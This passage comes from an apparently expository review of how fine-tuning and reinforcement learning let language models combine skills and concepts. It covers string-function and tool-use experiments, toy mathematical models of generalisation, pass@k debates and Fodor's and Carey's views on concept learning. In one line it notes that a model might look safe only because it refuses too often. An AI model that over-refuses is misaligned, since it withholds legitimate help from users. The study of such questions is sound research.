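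He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a small test of tool use, in which a model turns a request into calls to software functions. Training on 300 requests that each needed one call transferred poorly to requests that needed several, while training on 300 multi-call requests worked for both. However, multi-call requests can involve several independent tasks, such as getting the weather in different cities. The test therefore shows that models must learn to make several calls, but it is weaker evidence about using the result of one call in the next.

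### How small errors add up

A model that is good at each individual step can still be bad at long sequences of steps. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. Then its accuracy over T steps is pᵀ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

To get 90% of 30-step sequences right, the model would need about 99.65% accuracy per step. Small improvements in its separate skills, which a test of single operations might hardly detect, can therefore make it much better at sequences. Better results on long problems don't by themselves show that the model has learned anything new about combining skills.

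The calculation also assumes that steps within a sequence are no harder than steps on their own. He and colleagues give a more general bound:

P(sequence fails) ≤ C × ε

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how well the single-operation examples cover the situations that arise in sequences. To find C, take each situation, add up its probability at each step of a sequence that has gone correctly so far, and divide by its share of the single-operation examples. C is the largest of these ratios. With T steps and perfect coverage, C equals T. An error rate of 5% over 10 steps then gives a failure rate of at most 50%, compared with 40% if errors are independent.

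With poor coverage, the bound can be much worse. Suppose 1% of single-operation examples involve deleting an item from a very lopsided tree, but every ten-step sequence requires this exactly once. A model that always fails at this deletion and does everything else perfectly would get 99% of the single operations right and none of the sequences. Here C is 1/0.01 = 100, so the bound is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which matches the model's 100% failure rate on sequences.

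At the third level of combination, two branches can be ready at once, and the model then has to choose which to work on next. Single-operation training can't cover this situation, because a problem with only one operation never involves that choice.

Transfer from sequences to single operations is easier to explain. If a wrong first step always spoils the final answer, a model that gets 80% of sequences right must get the first step right at least 80% of the time. Success on sequences therefore guarantees some success on single operations, as long as they resemble those first steps.

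The model trained with RL on single string functions got about 90% of them right, but it scored below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on combinations of three. If its errors on each function were independent, it would have scored about 81% and 73%, so the compounding of these errors can't explain the drop. A better explanation, which fits the classification of its errors, is that the model failed to recognise or follow the combination.

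After RL on pairs, accuracy also fell faster than expected as more functions were combined. A score of 64% on pairs implies 80% per function, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but the model scored 27% and about 15%. Part of the reason may be that Yuan and colleagues taught the separate functions on strings of 3 to 10 characters, while several of the functions lengthen their input. For example, mirroring an eight-character string gives the next function 16 characters, more than the model handled when it learned that function.

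### A general ability with limits

Yuan and colleagues' model learned more than particular combinations, because none of the functions in the test had appeared in its RL training. They also tested whether the ability transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target number. For example, if the numbers are 95, 14 and 18 and the target is 99, one solution is 95 + 18 − 14.

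Without RL, a model that had learned the individual string functions and the basic skills for Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs solved about 6%, while the others solved almost none. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely, so the training transferred a way of using skills the model already had.

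What transfers to Countdown could be an ability to combine skills, or something broader, such as a tendency to work through long problems carefully. RL on single functions only partly controls for this, because those problems need less written reasoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using RL to train a model to apply one function to very long strings. If that helped with Countdown as much as training on pairs of functions did, the transfer would have come from learning to handle longer problems.

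He and colleagues found that training on sequences still helped when they changed the shape of the trees or the density of the graphs in the test problems. But it gave only modest gains on tasks that required a new skill, such as sorting points in two dimensions or turning a story about medical appointments into a tree.

The number of steps can also be a limit. Ma and Anand found that two-step examples did little for three-step programs, of which the model solved 1.0%. Adding 500 three-step examples raised this to 10.6% and raised the two-step rate from 20.4% to 28.2%, but the four-step rate only rose from 1.4% to 2.4%. Models generalised further on string functions, perhaps because each string problem includes the plan for solving it, while the number of possible programs grows rapidly with every step.

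The evidence suggests a general but limited ability to combine skills. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model seems to have learned to identify the functions, apply them in order and use each result in the next step. This chaining procedure doesn't require a composite concept for any particular pair of functions, because the model can write out the intermediate string every time.

The small model in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* came closer to making composite units. It learned to replace an ordered chain of rewrites with a single step and used these shortcuts repeatedly. Researchers could look for the same change in a larger model by training it heavily on one pair of string functions. If the model began to give the final string without writing the intermediate one, they could check whether it still computed the intermediate string internally or had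 learned the pair as a single function.

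## What mathematical models say about when concepts join

Fine-tuning rewards a model only for doing well on its training examples, and a long list of separate rules could do that just as well as one general concept. To find out why training would favour the general concept, researchers study networks simple enough that they can calculate what gradient descent will do. Gradient descent is the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The results suggest that training joins concepts when they have something in common, whether or not joining them leads to correct answers.

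### A toy harm detector

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose a base model represents each of n kinds of harm, such as blackmail or arson, by a vector u of length one, and any two of these vectors have cosine c. Fine-tuning trains a single detector w, whose response to an input x is w · x. Each training example moves w slightly towards that example's vector. If w starts at zero and every kind of harm gets equal training, w becomes a multiple of u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, so

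response to a trained kind ∝ 1 + (n − 1)c

response to an unseen kind ∝ nc

Suppose training covers n kinds, and every two kinds, trained or unseen, have vectors with cosine c. A trained kind gets 1 from its own vector and c from each of the other n − 1, while an unseen kind gets c from all n. With c = 0.1 and ten trained kinds, the totals are 1.9 and 1, so the unseen kind gets about 53% of the trained response. With a hundred trained kinds, it gets about 92%. If c = 0, it gets no response, however many kinds the training covers.

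We can see why by splitting each vector into a part that all harms share and a part of its own:

uᵢ = √c s + √(1 − c) pᵢ

where s and all the p's have length one and are at right angles to each other. Every example pushes the detector along s, but only examples of blackmail push it along blackmail's own direction. When c is 0.1, the shared part makes up just 10% of each harm's squared length. After training on a hundred kinds, it makes up 92% of the detector's.

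The general detector also needs smaller weights than a set of separate detectors, one for each kind. For it to respond with exactly 1 to every trained kind, the squared length of w must be n/(1 + (n − 1)c), or about 9.2 for a hundred kinds with c = 0.1. A hundred separate detectors would have a total squared length of 100. Gradient descent often favours solutions with small weights, so this difference matters. When c is 0, the two totals are equal.

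In this example, the shared direction s existed before fine-tuning, which only trained the detector to use it. Transfer to new kinds of harm therefore depends on structure the model already had. This is consistent with Mehri and Schütze's finding that models generalise best from relations they already represent in a simple linear way.

The detector also responds to harmless inputs that contain s. If "How do I kill a Python process?" contains as much of s as the harms do, it gets the same response as an unseen harm. Developers can add harmless examples that push the detector away from s. But if there are as many harmless kinds as harmful ones, and all of them share s equally, the pushes along s cancel. The response is then proportional to 1 − c for trained harms and zero for unseen ones, so the detector recognises only the harms it was trained on. To detect unseen harms, it needs another direction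 that the harms share and the harmless inputs lack, such as one for wanting to hurt somebody.

In a real model, fraud is presumably closer to forgery than to bomb-making, so learning to refuse fraud should transfer better to forgery. Fine-tuning can change the harm vectors as well as the detector. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for specific harms feed general "harmful request" features much as in the toy model, but testing the toy model would require the cosines in the base model. Researchers could measure these cosines, leave some kinds of harm out of fine-tuning, and check whether the model most reliably refuses the omitted harms closest to its training examples.

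### How factorisation fills in missing facts

The similarity between the harms was given in the toy example, but Huang and colleagues studied a network that has to find similarities itself. For example, the network might be trained on the facts that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris, then tested on whether it infers that Raul speaks French.

Their network has one attention layer with a single head. In the main analysis, attention is fixed and gives equal weight to the person and the relation ("lives in" or "speaks"), so the score of an answer a is

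score of a = W(a, person) + W(a, relation)

W is a table with a row for each answer and a column for each person and relation. In a real transformer, W is the product of an output matrix and a value matrix, W = W_O W_Vᵀ. Theorists often merge the two into one matrix to simplify their calculations. If the inner dimension is large enough, both versions can represent the same tables, so merging seems harmless.

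The two versions learn differently. One experiment divided 80 people into 20 groups of four. Each group had its own fact and implication, but the training data gave the implication for only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices correctly inferred the implications for the other people.

The difference comes from how the size of a solution is measured. Once the model gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger, so the result depends on the direction in which they grow. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent tends towards the direction that puts every correct training answer ahead of its rivals by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. For the merged matrix, size is the sum of its squared entries. For separate matrices, it is half the sum of the squared entries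 in both. The minimum of this half-sum for a given table is the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. A table has a low nuclear norm if a few patterns account for most of it.

A two-by-two table illustrates the effect, though the actual problem constrains margins between answers instead of fixing the entries.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

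The training data fix three entries and leave x free. The two measures of size are

sum of squares = 3 + x²

nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

The sum of squares is smallest when x = 0, which leaves Raul's language blank. The nuclear norm is smallest when x = 1, where it equals 2, compared with about 2.24 when x = 0. At x = 1, the two columns are identical, so the model can use one pattern for both people. The same tendency to reuse a pattern might help explain why fine-tuned GPT-3.5 treated a codename as Paris, since the codename's distances matched those of a city the model had already learned about.

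### What the theorem proves

Suppose that in each group, m_train people have both the fact and the implication in the training data, and m_test people have only the fact. If every trained answer leads by at least 1, Huang and colleagues prove that in the smallest solution for separate matrices

lead of the correct unseen implication ≥ min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

With one person of the first kind and three of the second, as in the experiment, the lead is at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. The lead is positive even if only one person in each group has both, which could explain why a few examples are enough. For the merged matrix, the correct implication has no lead over the others.

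The proof for the merged matrix uses symmetry. The training data don't favour French over German for Raul, so the smallest solution gives both the same score. The proof for separate matrices uses the fact that relabelling the groups doesn't change the problem. Averaging a best solution over all relabellings therefore gives another best solution, in which every group follows the same simple pattern. This leaves only a few unknown numbers, so the researchers can write the nuclear norm as a formula and minimise it. At the minimum, the entries for the missing implications are positive.

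This result describes the best solution, which training may not find. Training does move towards it for the merged matrix, because the problem has no false optimum. For separate matrices, researchers have proved this when there are two possible answers, but Huang and colleagues only conjecture it for more than two. They also assume groups of equal size, tokens represented by vectors at right angles, some regularity conditions, and training with very small steps for an unlimited time. When attention can also change, they prove only that the merged version fails.

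### One cause of valid and spurious inferences

The proof doesn't depend on what the words mean. If Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model will conclude that Raul, who also lives in Paris, codes in Java too. The same preference for shared patterns therefore produces both a sensible inference, that Raul speaks French, and a baseless one. The first is sensible only because living in Paris makes someone likely to speak French, a fact that isn't in the training data.

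Huang and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for both kinds of inference. They used 100 invented people in five groups of 20, and gave the implication for four people in each group. They ranked ten candidate answers by probability, with 0 as the top rank. When cities were paired with the right languages, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairings, such as countries with programming languages or sports with kinds of music, the average rank of the "correct" answer ranged from 0.15 to 4.55.

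A random order of all ten candidates would give an average rank of 4.5, but a model that knew only that the answer should be a kind of music, and guessed among the five options, would average 2. Compared with that guessing, the models clearly learned many but not all of the arbitrary links. Ten of the 20 combinations of model and arbitrary pairing had an average rank below 1, and three were no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each combination and reported the best, which makes the links look easier to learn than they would be with a rate chosen in advance.

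In another test, the researchers paired real people's birthplaces with randomly chosen sports. All five models ranked the assigned sport better than chance among the ten sports, with average ranks from 0.68 to 3.30. The tendency therefore extends to real people.

The large models learned true links much better than arbitrary ones, although the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. The theorem assumes that every token starts out unrelated to every other, which is false for a pretrained model. Such a model already connects Paris with French, so fine-tuning doesn't have to build the link from a few examples. The sensitivity to learning rate is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which describes unlimited training in very small steps.

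### When the order of training matters

If an inference depends on a similarity, the model may have to learn the similarity first. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) proved this for a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose a model should infer that a chair is furniture from three facts: chairs are for resting, sofas are for resting, and sofas are furniture. If it learns what both objects are for before it learns that sofas are furniture, their internal vectors become nearly parallel, and it infers that chairs are furniture too. If it learns last that sofas are for resting, the vectors stay nearly at right angles, and it does no better than chance on the inference.

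In the proof, the layer that could align the vectors is frozen before training on the last fact, so the second failure is almost inevitable. But GPT-2 showed the same pattern when trained on artificial data with no layers frozen. It succeeded on every test when the similarity came first in training and on 0.7% of tests when it came last.

Pretrained models showed a weaker version of the effect. Qwen-3-8B made the right inference 84% of the time when the researchers mixed all the facts, 75% when the similarity came first and 34% when it came last. Two smaller models also did worst when the similarity came last, but still succeeded 53% and 33% of the time. In those two models, the objects' vectors had a cosine above 0.6 in every condition, so the assumption that they start out unrelated fails here as well. Some of the successes may not have come from fine-tuning, since a pretrained model probably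 knows that a chair is furniture.

The same mathematics partly explains why models struggle to combine two newly taught facts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (Lin, Chen and Xu, 2025) traces the problem to the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues suspected. Nothing in the training data requires a model to represent Hay the same way as an answer and as the subject of a question. Adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself, in effect "Hay is Hay", allows even a one-layer network to give Hay's birthplace when asked where Russ's spouse was born. Without these examples, there is no shared pattern for the preference for a low nuclear norm to act on.

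The one-layer network, however, learns a direct association between Russ and the birthplace instead of reasoning in two steps. As the researchers increased the number of relations in the first hop from one to nine, accuracy fell in both this network and several modern transformer designs. Errors compounding over steps can't explain the drop in a network that takes only one step. Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining gives large models a partial bridge by teaching them to copy and restate text. But fine-tuned models performed at chance on invented couples like Russ and Hay, so a general ability to copy isn't enough. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) approaches the problem by changing only the distribution of the training data.

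### Finding a new way to reach old facts

In all these cases, the network had to learn new facts or links, but fine-tuning can also teach a model a new way to recall facts it already has. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the right continuation is "Greece". The prompt contains no instruction to name the country, so the model has to infer from the examples which kind of fact to recall.

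Researchers trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight attributes each. In the text, 80 filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute, and the statistics of the filler indicated which kind of attribute would follow. The model learned the facts, but its accuracy was near zero on prompts without filler. After the researchers fine-tuned it on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could also answer them for the other half. Fine-tuning on prompts with one to five filler tokens, too few to identify the kind of attribute reliably, also worked, so the model had learned more than the test format.

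To explain this, Vasudeva and colleagues built a one-layer model with two main attention heads. The relation head raises the score of every attribute of the right kind, such as every country. The subject head lowers the score of every attribute that doesn't belong to the subject. For the Parthenon prompt, they give these scores.

| Candidate | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
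| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric (the Parthenon's style) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AD 80 (when the Colosseum opened) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

During pretraining, the relation head relies on an explicit token for the kind of attribute. Fine-tuning trains it to use the examples instead, so that "Canada" and "Italy" both raise the scores of all countries. This is a simple form of aggregation, though the group of countries already existed before fine-tuning. The subject head keeps its stored facts, so the new method also works for subjects that were absent from fine-tuning.

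The researchers prove that, starting from the pretrained version of this construction, one or two steps of gradient descent on each relevant matrix are enough for perfect accuracy on all subjects. In the first step, the relation head learns which attributes belong together, and in the second it learns to attend to them. The proof assumes many subjects, few examples per prompt, and fine-tuning data that include every attribute value. It therefore covers subjects missing from the fine-tuning data, but not missing attribute values, such as a country.

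Experiments with a similar one-layer model supported this last condition. The model did better on held-out subjects when fine-tuning covered more attribute values. It did worse after pretraining on 2,048 subjects than on 256, although it recalled the facts perfectly in both cases. With more subjects, its heads were less clearly specialized. How a model stores its knowledge can therefore affect what fine-tuning achieves, even when the model recalls the facts equally well.

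The construction has an easier task than it might, because each answer belongs to only one kind of attribute. "Italy" can only be a country, but "Boston" could be where Jack was born or where he works. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, allow such overlaps. They store all the facts in a frozen part of the network and train only its attention. Given two example pairs, the network must avoid confusing the correct relation with one that swaps the two answers. If v₁ and v₂ are the attention weights on the first person and answer, and v₃ and v₄ those on the second, the correct relation's lead over the swapped one is proportional to

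(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄)

With equal weights of 0.25, the lead is zero. With weights of 0.3 on each part of the first pair and 0.2 on each part of the second, the lead is positive, so the network learns to favour one pair over the other. In experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for the network to identify the relation accurately. However, the training also supplied the correct relation as an intermediate step, and without that step the theoretical model can't exceed an accuracy of one in three.

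Neither study tested large language models. The closest evidence Vasudeva and colleagues discuss is Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies. Fine-tuning a model on questions about some people helped it answer questions about others, but those questions named the attribute, so the model didn't have to infer it. The finding that pretraining alone isn't enough probably doesn't carry over to large models, whose pretraining text contains lists and tables as well as sentences. Even GPT-3 could follow examples in a prompt without any fine-tuning.

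Large models may not need to see every attribute value either. Vasudeva and colleagues' proof requires this because it represents all tokens by vectors at right angles to each other, which corresponds to c = 0 in the toy detector. If a pretrained model represents countries by similar vectors, fine-tuning on some countries should also help with the rest. Researchers could test this by leaving several countries out of the fine-tuning data and checking whether the model is more accurate on those whose vectors are more similar to those of the countries it saw.

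## Whether recombination is genuine generalisation

The toy harm detector responded to kinds of harm that were missing from its training, but only because all the harm vectors already shared a direction. We could call this generalisation, because the detector handles new cases, or say that training only uncovered a direction that already existed. The same question arises with real models. Some researchers argue that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model presents its answers, or makes solutions it could already produce more frequent. Others have trained models to solve problems that they previously seemed unable to solve.

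### How little fine-tuning needs to add

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning it as an assistant teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few examples should be enough. They turned a base model into a strong instruction follower by fine-tuning it on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with responses in a uniform style.

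Style does seem to need little training. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that models made fewer style and format errors after only 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving with more. After 100 examples, a model could write something that looked like a solution to a maths problem but was wrong. The paper concludes that models don't learn all their capabilities in pretraining. It also allows that fine-tuning may have taught them to apply reasoning they already had. Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of examples can't show which explanation is right.

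*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) retrains only a base model's output layer, which turns the final activations into token probabilities, and counts whatever the model can then do as superficial. This retraining was enough for safety, but not for maths problems. The safety result suggests that the base model's final activations already differed between harmful and harmless requests, because a linear output layer could not otherwise treat them differently. But a weighted sum of signals for many separate harms could provide that difference without a general "harmful request" concept. The model could also look safe because it refused too often.

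Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms "knowledge" and "format" with a quantity:

C(task, δ | model) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on the task, given the model's weights

The hypothesis then says that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs containing compressed prompts, training examples or weight changes. With the open model OLMo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised accuracy on school maths problems from below 30% to 72.2%. Getting the best score from a smaller model, SmolLM3, took a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. How superficial fine-tuning looks therefore depends on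 the target score, and the researchers decline to name a threshold.

A short program is compatible with a new concept, however. Suppose that fine-tuning builds a general feature by connecting 50 of the 30 million features in Claude's dictionary. The number of ways to choose them is huge, but its logarithm is modest:

log₂(number of ways to choose 50 from 30 million) ≈ 1,030 bits

That is about 130 bytes, not counting the strengths of the connections. A composite concept should be short to describe once its parts exist. Fine-tuning's small contribution is evidence that the parts came from pretraining, which nobody proposing a composite concept denies, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning joined them.

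### Success over many attempts

A second argument, about RL, comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of problems solved within k attempts is called pass@k. With k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it estimates the share of problems a model can solve at all.

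In a hypothetical test with two problems, A and B, the base model solves each in 5% of attempts. After RL, the model always solves A and never solves B.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@14 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 51% | 96% |
| After RL | 50% | 50% | 50% |

RL makes this model ten times as accurate, but the base model solves more problems when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The researchers conclude that RL makes correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and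 that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The base model also gave a high probability to solutions written by the RL-trained model, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

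The result isn't peculiar to early RL methods. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared twenty released RL-trained models with the models they started from, and divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = finishing + reliability + reach

The gain from RL training can be split into finishing, reliability and reach. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right more often after finishing. Reach is the number of problems the RL-trained model solved that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong each time, minus the reverse cases. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, five (3.5%) still counted as reach after further sampling and reading of the outputs.

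Yang also looked for the step that made the RL-trained model's answer right where the starting model had failed. In a random sample of physics problems, all 26 decisive steps also appeared in the starting model's other answers. In 17 cases, its wrong answers contained the step but didn't carry it through. RL therefore seems to have improved how the models used steps they already had. These starting models had already learned to reason at length from stronger models, so the comparison can't show where the steps first came from.

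In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on a small Qwen model's activations from before and throughout RL, so its dictionary could represent a new feature if RL had made one. However, they used only activations from the end of each prompt, so the SAE could have missed a feature that appears during reasoning. The features that grew the most were those marking arithmetic signs, new steps and the layout of formulas. Adding these features to the original model raised its score from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as RL's 17.5%, when answers had to be in a particular wrapper. The scores changed much less when the researchers ignored the wrapper, so most of this gain was in presentation.

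### Why frequency does not settle the matter

The sampling argument is about what a model writes, while the claim about composite concepts is about how the model produces it. Suppose a solution requires six choices, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time, independently of the others. It will get all six right in one attempt out of 64 on average, so it will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If fine-tuning then creates a concept that guides all six choices, the model will succeed every time. The base model could already write these solutions, but it didn't have the concept. Pass@k would look the same if the base model already had the concept but seldom used it.

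New experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues illustrate this with two strategies for their symbolic arithmetic problems, working forwards from the start and working backwards from the result, each of which suits one type of problem. Models that had imitated only one strategy levelled off at about 60% or 50% accuracy on longer problems during RL. Models that had imitated both, assigned to problems at random, reached at least 95%. During RL they had learned which strategy suited which type of problem, which the examples had not taught them. The researchers saw no new strategies and describe the change as selection. It is also a new connection between two things the models already knew, the type of problem and the way to solve it.

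### Problems a model almost never solves

A problem that the starting model fails over many attempts but learns to solve through RL would directly answer Yue and colleagues. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, based such problems on an old computer game called Manufactoria. The model has to write a program that sorts robots by the colours on their tapes. One kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of a tape, and another adds a colour to the end. In one family of problems, the program must accept only tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language, so no model could have seen it in pretraining.

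Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems in 128 attempts. Ordinary RL also failed because it had no successes to reinforce. The researchers therefore first rewarded partial success, measured by the share of test tapes a program handled correctly, and later rewarded only perfect programs. For about 450 further steps, fewer than 1% of programs were perfect. Then the success rate rose abruptly to almost 100%.

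This is difficult to describe as making an existing solution more frequent. If each of the 100 test problems got 128 attempts, the starting model failed all 12,800 attempts, and its average success rate was probably below 3/12,800, or about one in 4,300. The claim that a solution was already available only means something if we limit the number of attempts, because nearly every string of tokens has some tiny probability. Yue and colleagues themselves note that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution.

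The method failed on a harder family of Manufactoria problems, where the model never wrote a perfect program. An alternative to partial rewards was to train on easier families first. Training on repeated-pattern problems prepared the model for the sequence problems, but training on number-comparison problems, which were about equally difficult, did not. We would expect this if the model had to build the new procedure from suitable parts.

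Other replies are weaker evidence against the sampling argument. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to act as an agent, which takes a series of actions instead of writing one answer. After three rounds of RL, the best of two attempts by the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen by the original model. But sixteen attempts may be too few, because the base model in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at k = 256, but its method includes guidance from a teacher on problems the model can't solve. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raises pass@k at every k they tried, so any new ability may have come from the teacher.

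The evidence on longer training is mixed. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged RL (ProRL) extended what a model could solve, particularly on puzzles where the base model did badly. A later version, ProRL v2, is one of Yang's twenty models, and its whole gain on physics came from finishing in time. Du and colleagues continued RL for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau and raised accuracy, ignoring format, from 30.0% to 40.8%. But when they took 29 problems that the model solved only after RL and gave a related base model 64 attempts at each, it solved them all. So longer training can improve reasoning without taking a model beyond what it could already do occasionally.

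### Combinations in the pretraining text

Researchers might also credit fine-tuning with combinations that a model learned in pretraining. For example, many websites' rules list threats, fraud and weapon sales together as forbidden content, and a base model could learn from such lists to group these harms. This is a serious objection to the proposal about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This objection is weaker for experiments with invented material, such as the Manufactoria language or Yuan and colleagues' string functions. But pretraining text contains descriptions of simple machines that process symbols one at a time, as well as nested function calls. Experiments with invented material can therefore show that a particular combination is new, but not that the general way of combining is new.

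The objection is weak when it is too general, because almost anything people work out also follows a pattern they have met before, and we don't usually conclude that they learned nothing. It is more useful when it is about a specific combination, since researchers can then check whether that combination occurs in the training text. They could do this with OLMo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They could find the passages that treat several harms as one category, remove them, pretrain a small model on the rest, and test whether fine-tuning it to refuse requests involving some of those harms still makes it refuse requests involving the others.

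### New cases from old parts

In machine learning, a model generalises if it does well on cases that its training didn't include. This definition doesn't require the model to have new parts. A straight line fitted to the heights and weights of a hundred people generalises if it predicts another person's weight, even though the method can only produce lines. By the same standard, a "harmful request" feature generalises if it causes a model to refuse a kind of harm absent from fine-tuning, even if all the feature's inputs are older features. Evidence that these older features activate it helps to rule out the possibility that the model memorised a list of harmful requests.

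Lindsey and colleagues claim less than this about Haiku. They tentatively hypothesise that features for separate harms are "wired together" in fine-tuning, which leaves open whether the resulting concept covers harms missing from fine-tuning. They also write that the model's computations "generalize across disparate contexts", but this describes the finished model's abilities as a whole, not what fine-tuning added.

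Generalisation also depends on how far the new cases are from the old ones. Sun and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with six separate complications such as gravity or a moving container, and then tested it in three ways. Success fell from 70–85% at the difficulty level used in training to single digits on the hardest versions of the same problems. It was 60–70% on problems that paired complications training had kept apart, such as gravity in a moving container, compared with almost zero before RL. It stayed near zero on problems that required a different idea, such as recognising a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

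The model generalised to new combinations but not to problems that needed a new idea, so whether someone calls this genuine generalisation could depend on which result they see. The researchers suggest that programs are unusually easy to combine, because a model can join two pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning. This might explain why combining skills worked better here than in the *OMEGA* mathematics problems.

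### Can combining concepts add expressive power?

Philosophers and psychologists had a similar dispute about human minds long before language models. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people can't learn concepts that let them express something they couldn't express before.

1. To learn a concept, people form a hypothesis about what falls under it and test the hypothesis on examples.
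2. To form the hypothesis, they must already be able to represent the condition it states. Someone who guesses that an allergen is a food whose proteins provoke an immune reaction must already have the concepts of food, protein and immune reaction.
3. They could therefore already express the new concept, if only as a long phrase.

On this view, learning can give people a convenient unit and new beliefs, but it doesn't extend the range of what they can think. Since learning has to start from some concepts, Fodor concluded that the basic ones must be innate.

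How the argument applies to a neural network depends on what we hold fixed. A network's architecture determines which calculations it could perform with some choice of weights, and no training changes that. In this sense, neither pretraining nor fine-tuning adds expressive power, so the argument gives no reason to credit pretraining with all of a model's concepts.

If we hold the base model's weights fixed instead, fine-tuning can add something even when it uses only old parts. Let f be 1 when a text mentions a harm and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 when somebody makes a request. Suppose a later layer can use only weighted sums of these features:

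af + br + c

We want this sum to be 1 when both features are present and 0 in every other case. When neither is present, the sum is c, so c must be 0. When only the harm is present, the sum is a, so a must be 0, and b must be 0 for the same reason. But then the sum is also 0 when both are present, so no choice of weights works. If fine-tuning creates a feature g that is active only when f and r are both present, the later layer can use g directly. A whole network can learn to calculate g, which is Fodor's point, but until it does, later layers lack a signal that they could use.

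The psychologist Susan Carey rejected Fodor's first step. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argued that people can build new basic concepts without first being able to state them. Her main example is counting. Young children can recite "one, two, three, four" before they know what most of the words mean, so the words begin as placeholders. They learn the meanings of the first few one at a time, often months apart. Then they notice that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one object, which gives the rest of the words their meanings. According to Carey, children's earlier ways of representing quantity, which track a few objects or estimate larger amounts, can't express exactly seven.

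Her critics reply that a child couldn't draw this conclusion without already having some concept of "one more". If so, the child has combined old concepts after all. The disagreement is hard to settle with children because nobody can inspect the concepts they start with.

In the codename experiments, "City 50337" begins as a placeholder, as in Carey's account, but it ends up standing for Paris, so it expresses nothing new. Even the function x + 883 looks like a combination in Fodor's sense. A clear example of Carey's account would be a learned unit that no short combination of the base model's features could replace without a loss in performance.

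### Systematicity

Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made a different demand in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which concerns human thought and the neural networks of the time. People who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity, and explained it by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts arranged differently. They accepted that researchers could train a network to handle both sentences. But they objected that researchers could equally well train one to handle only the first, so the design of a network doesn't explain why people always have both abilities.

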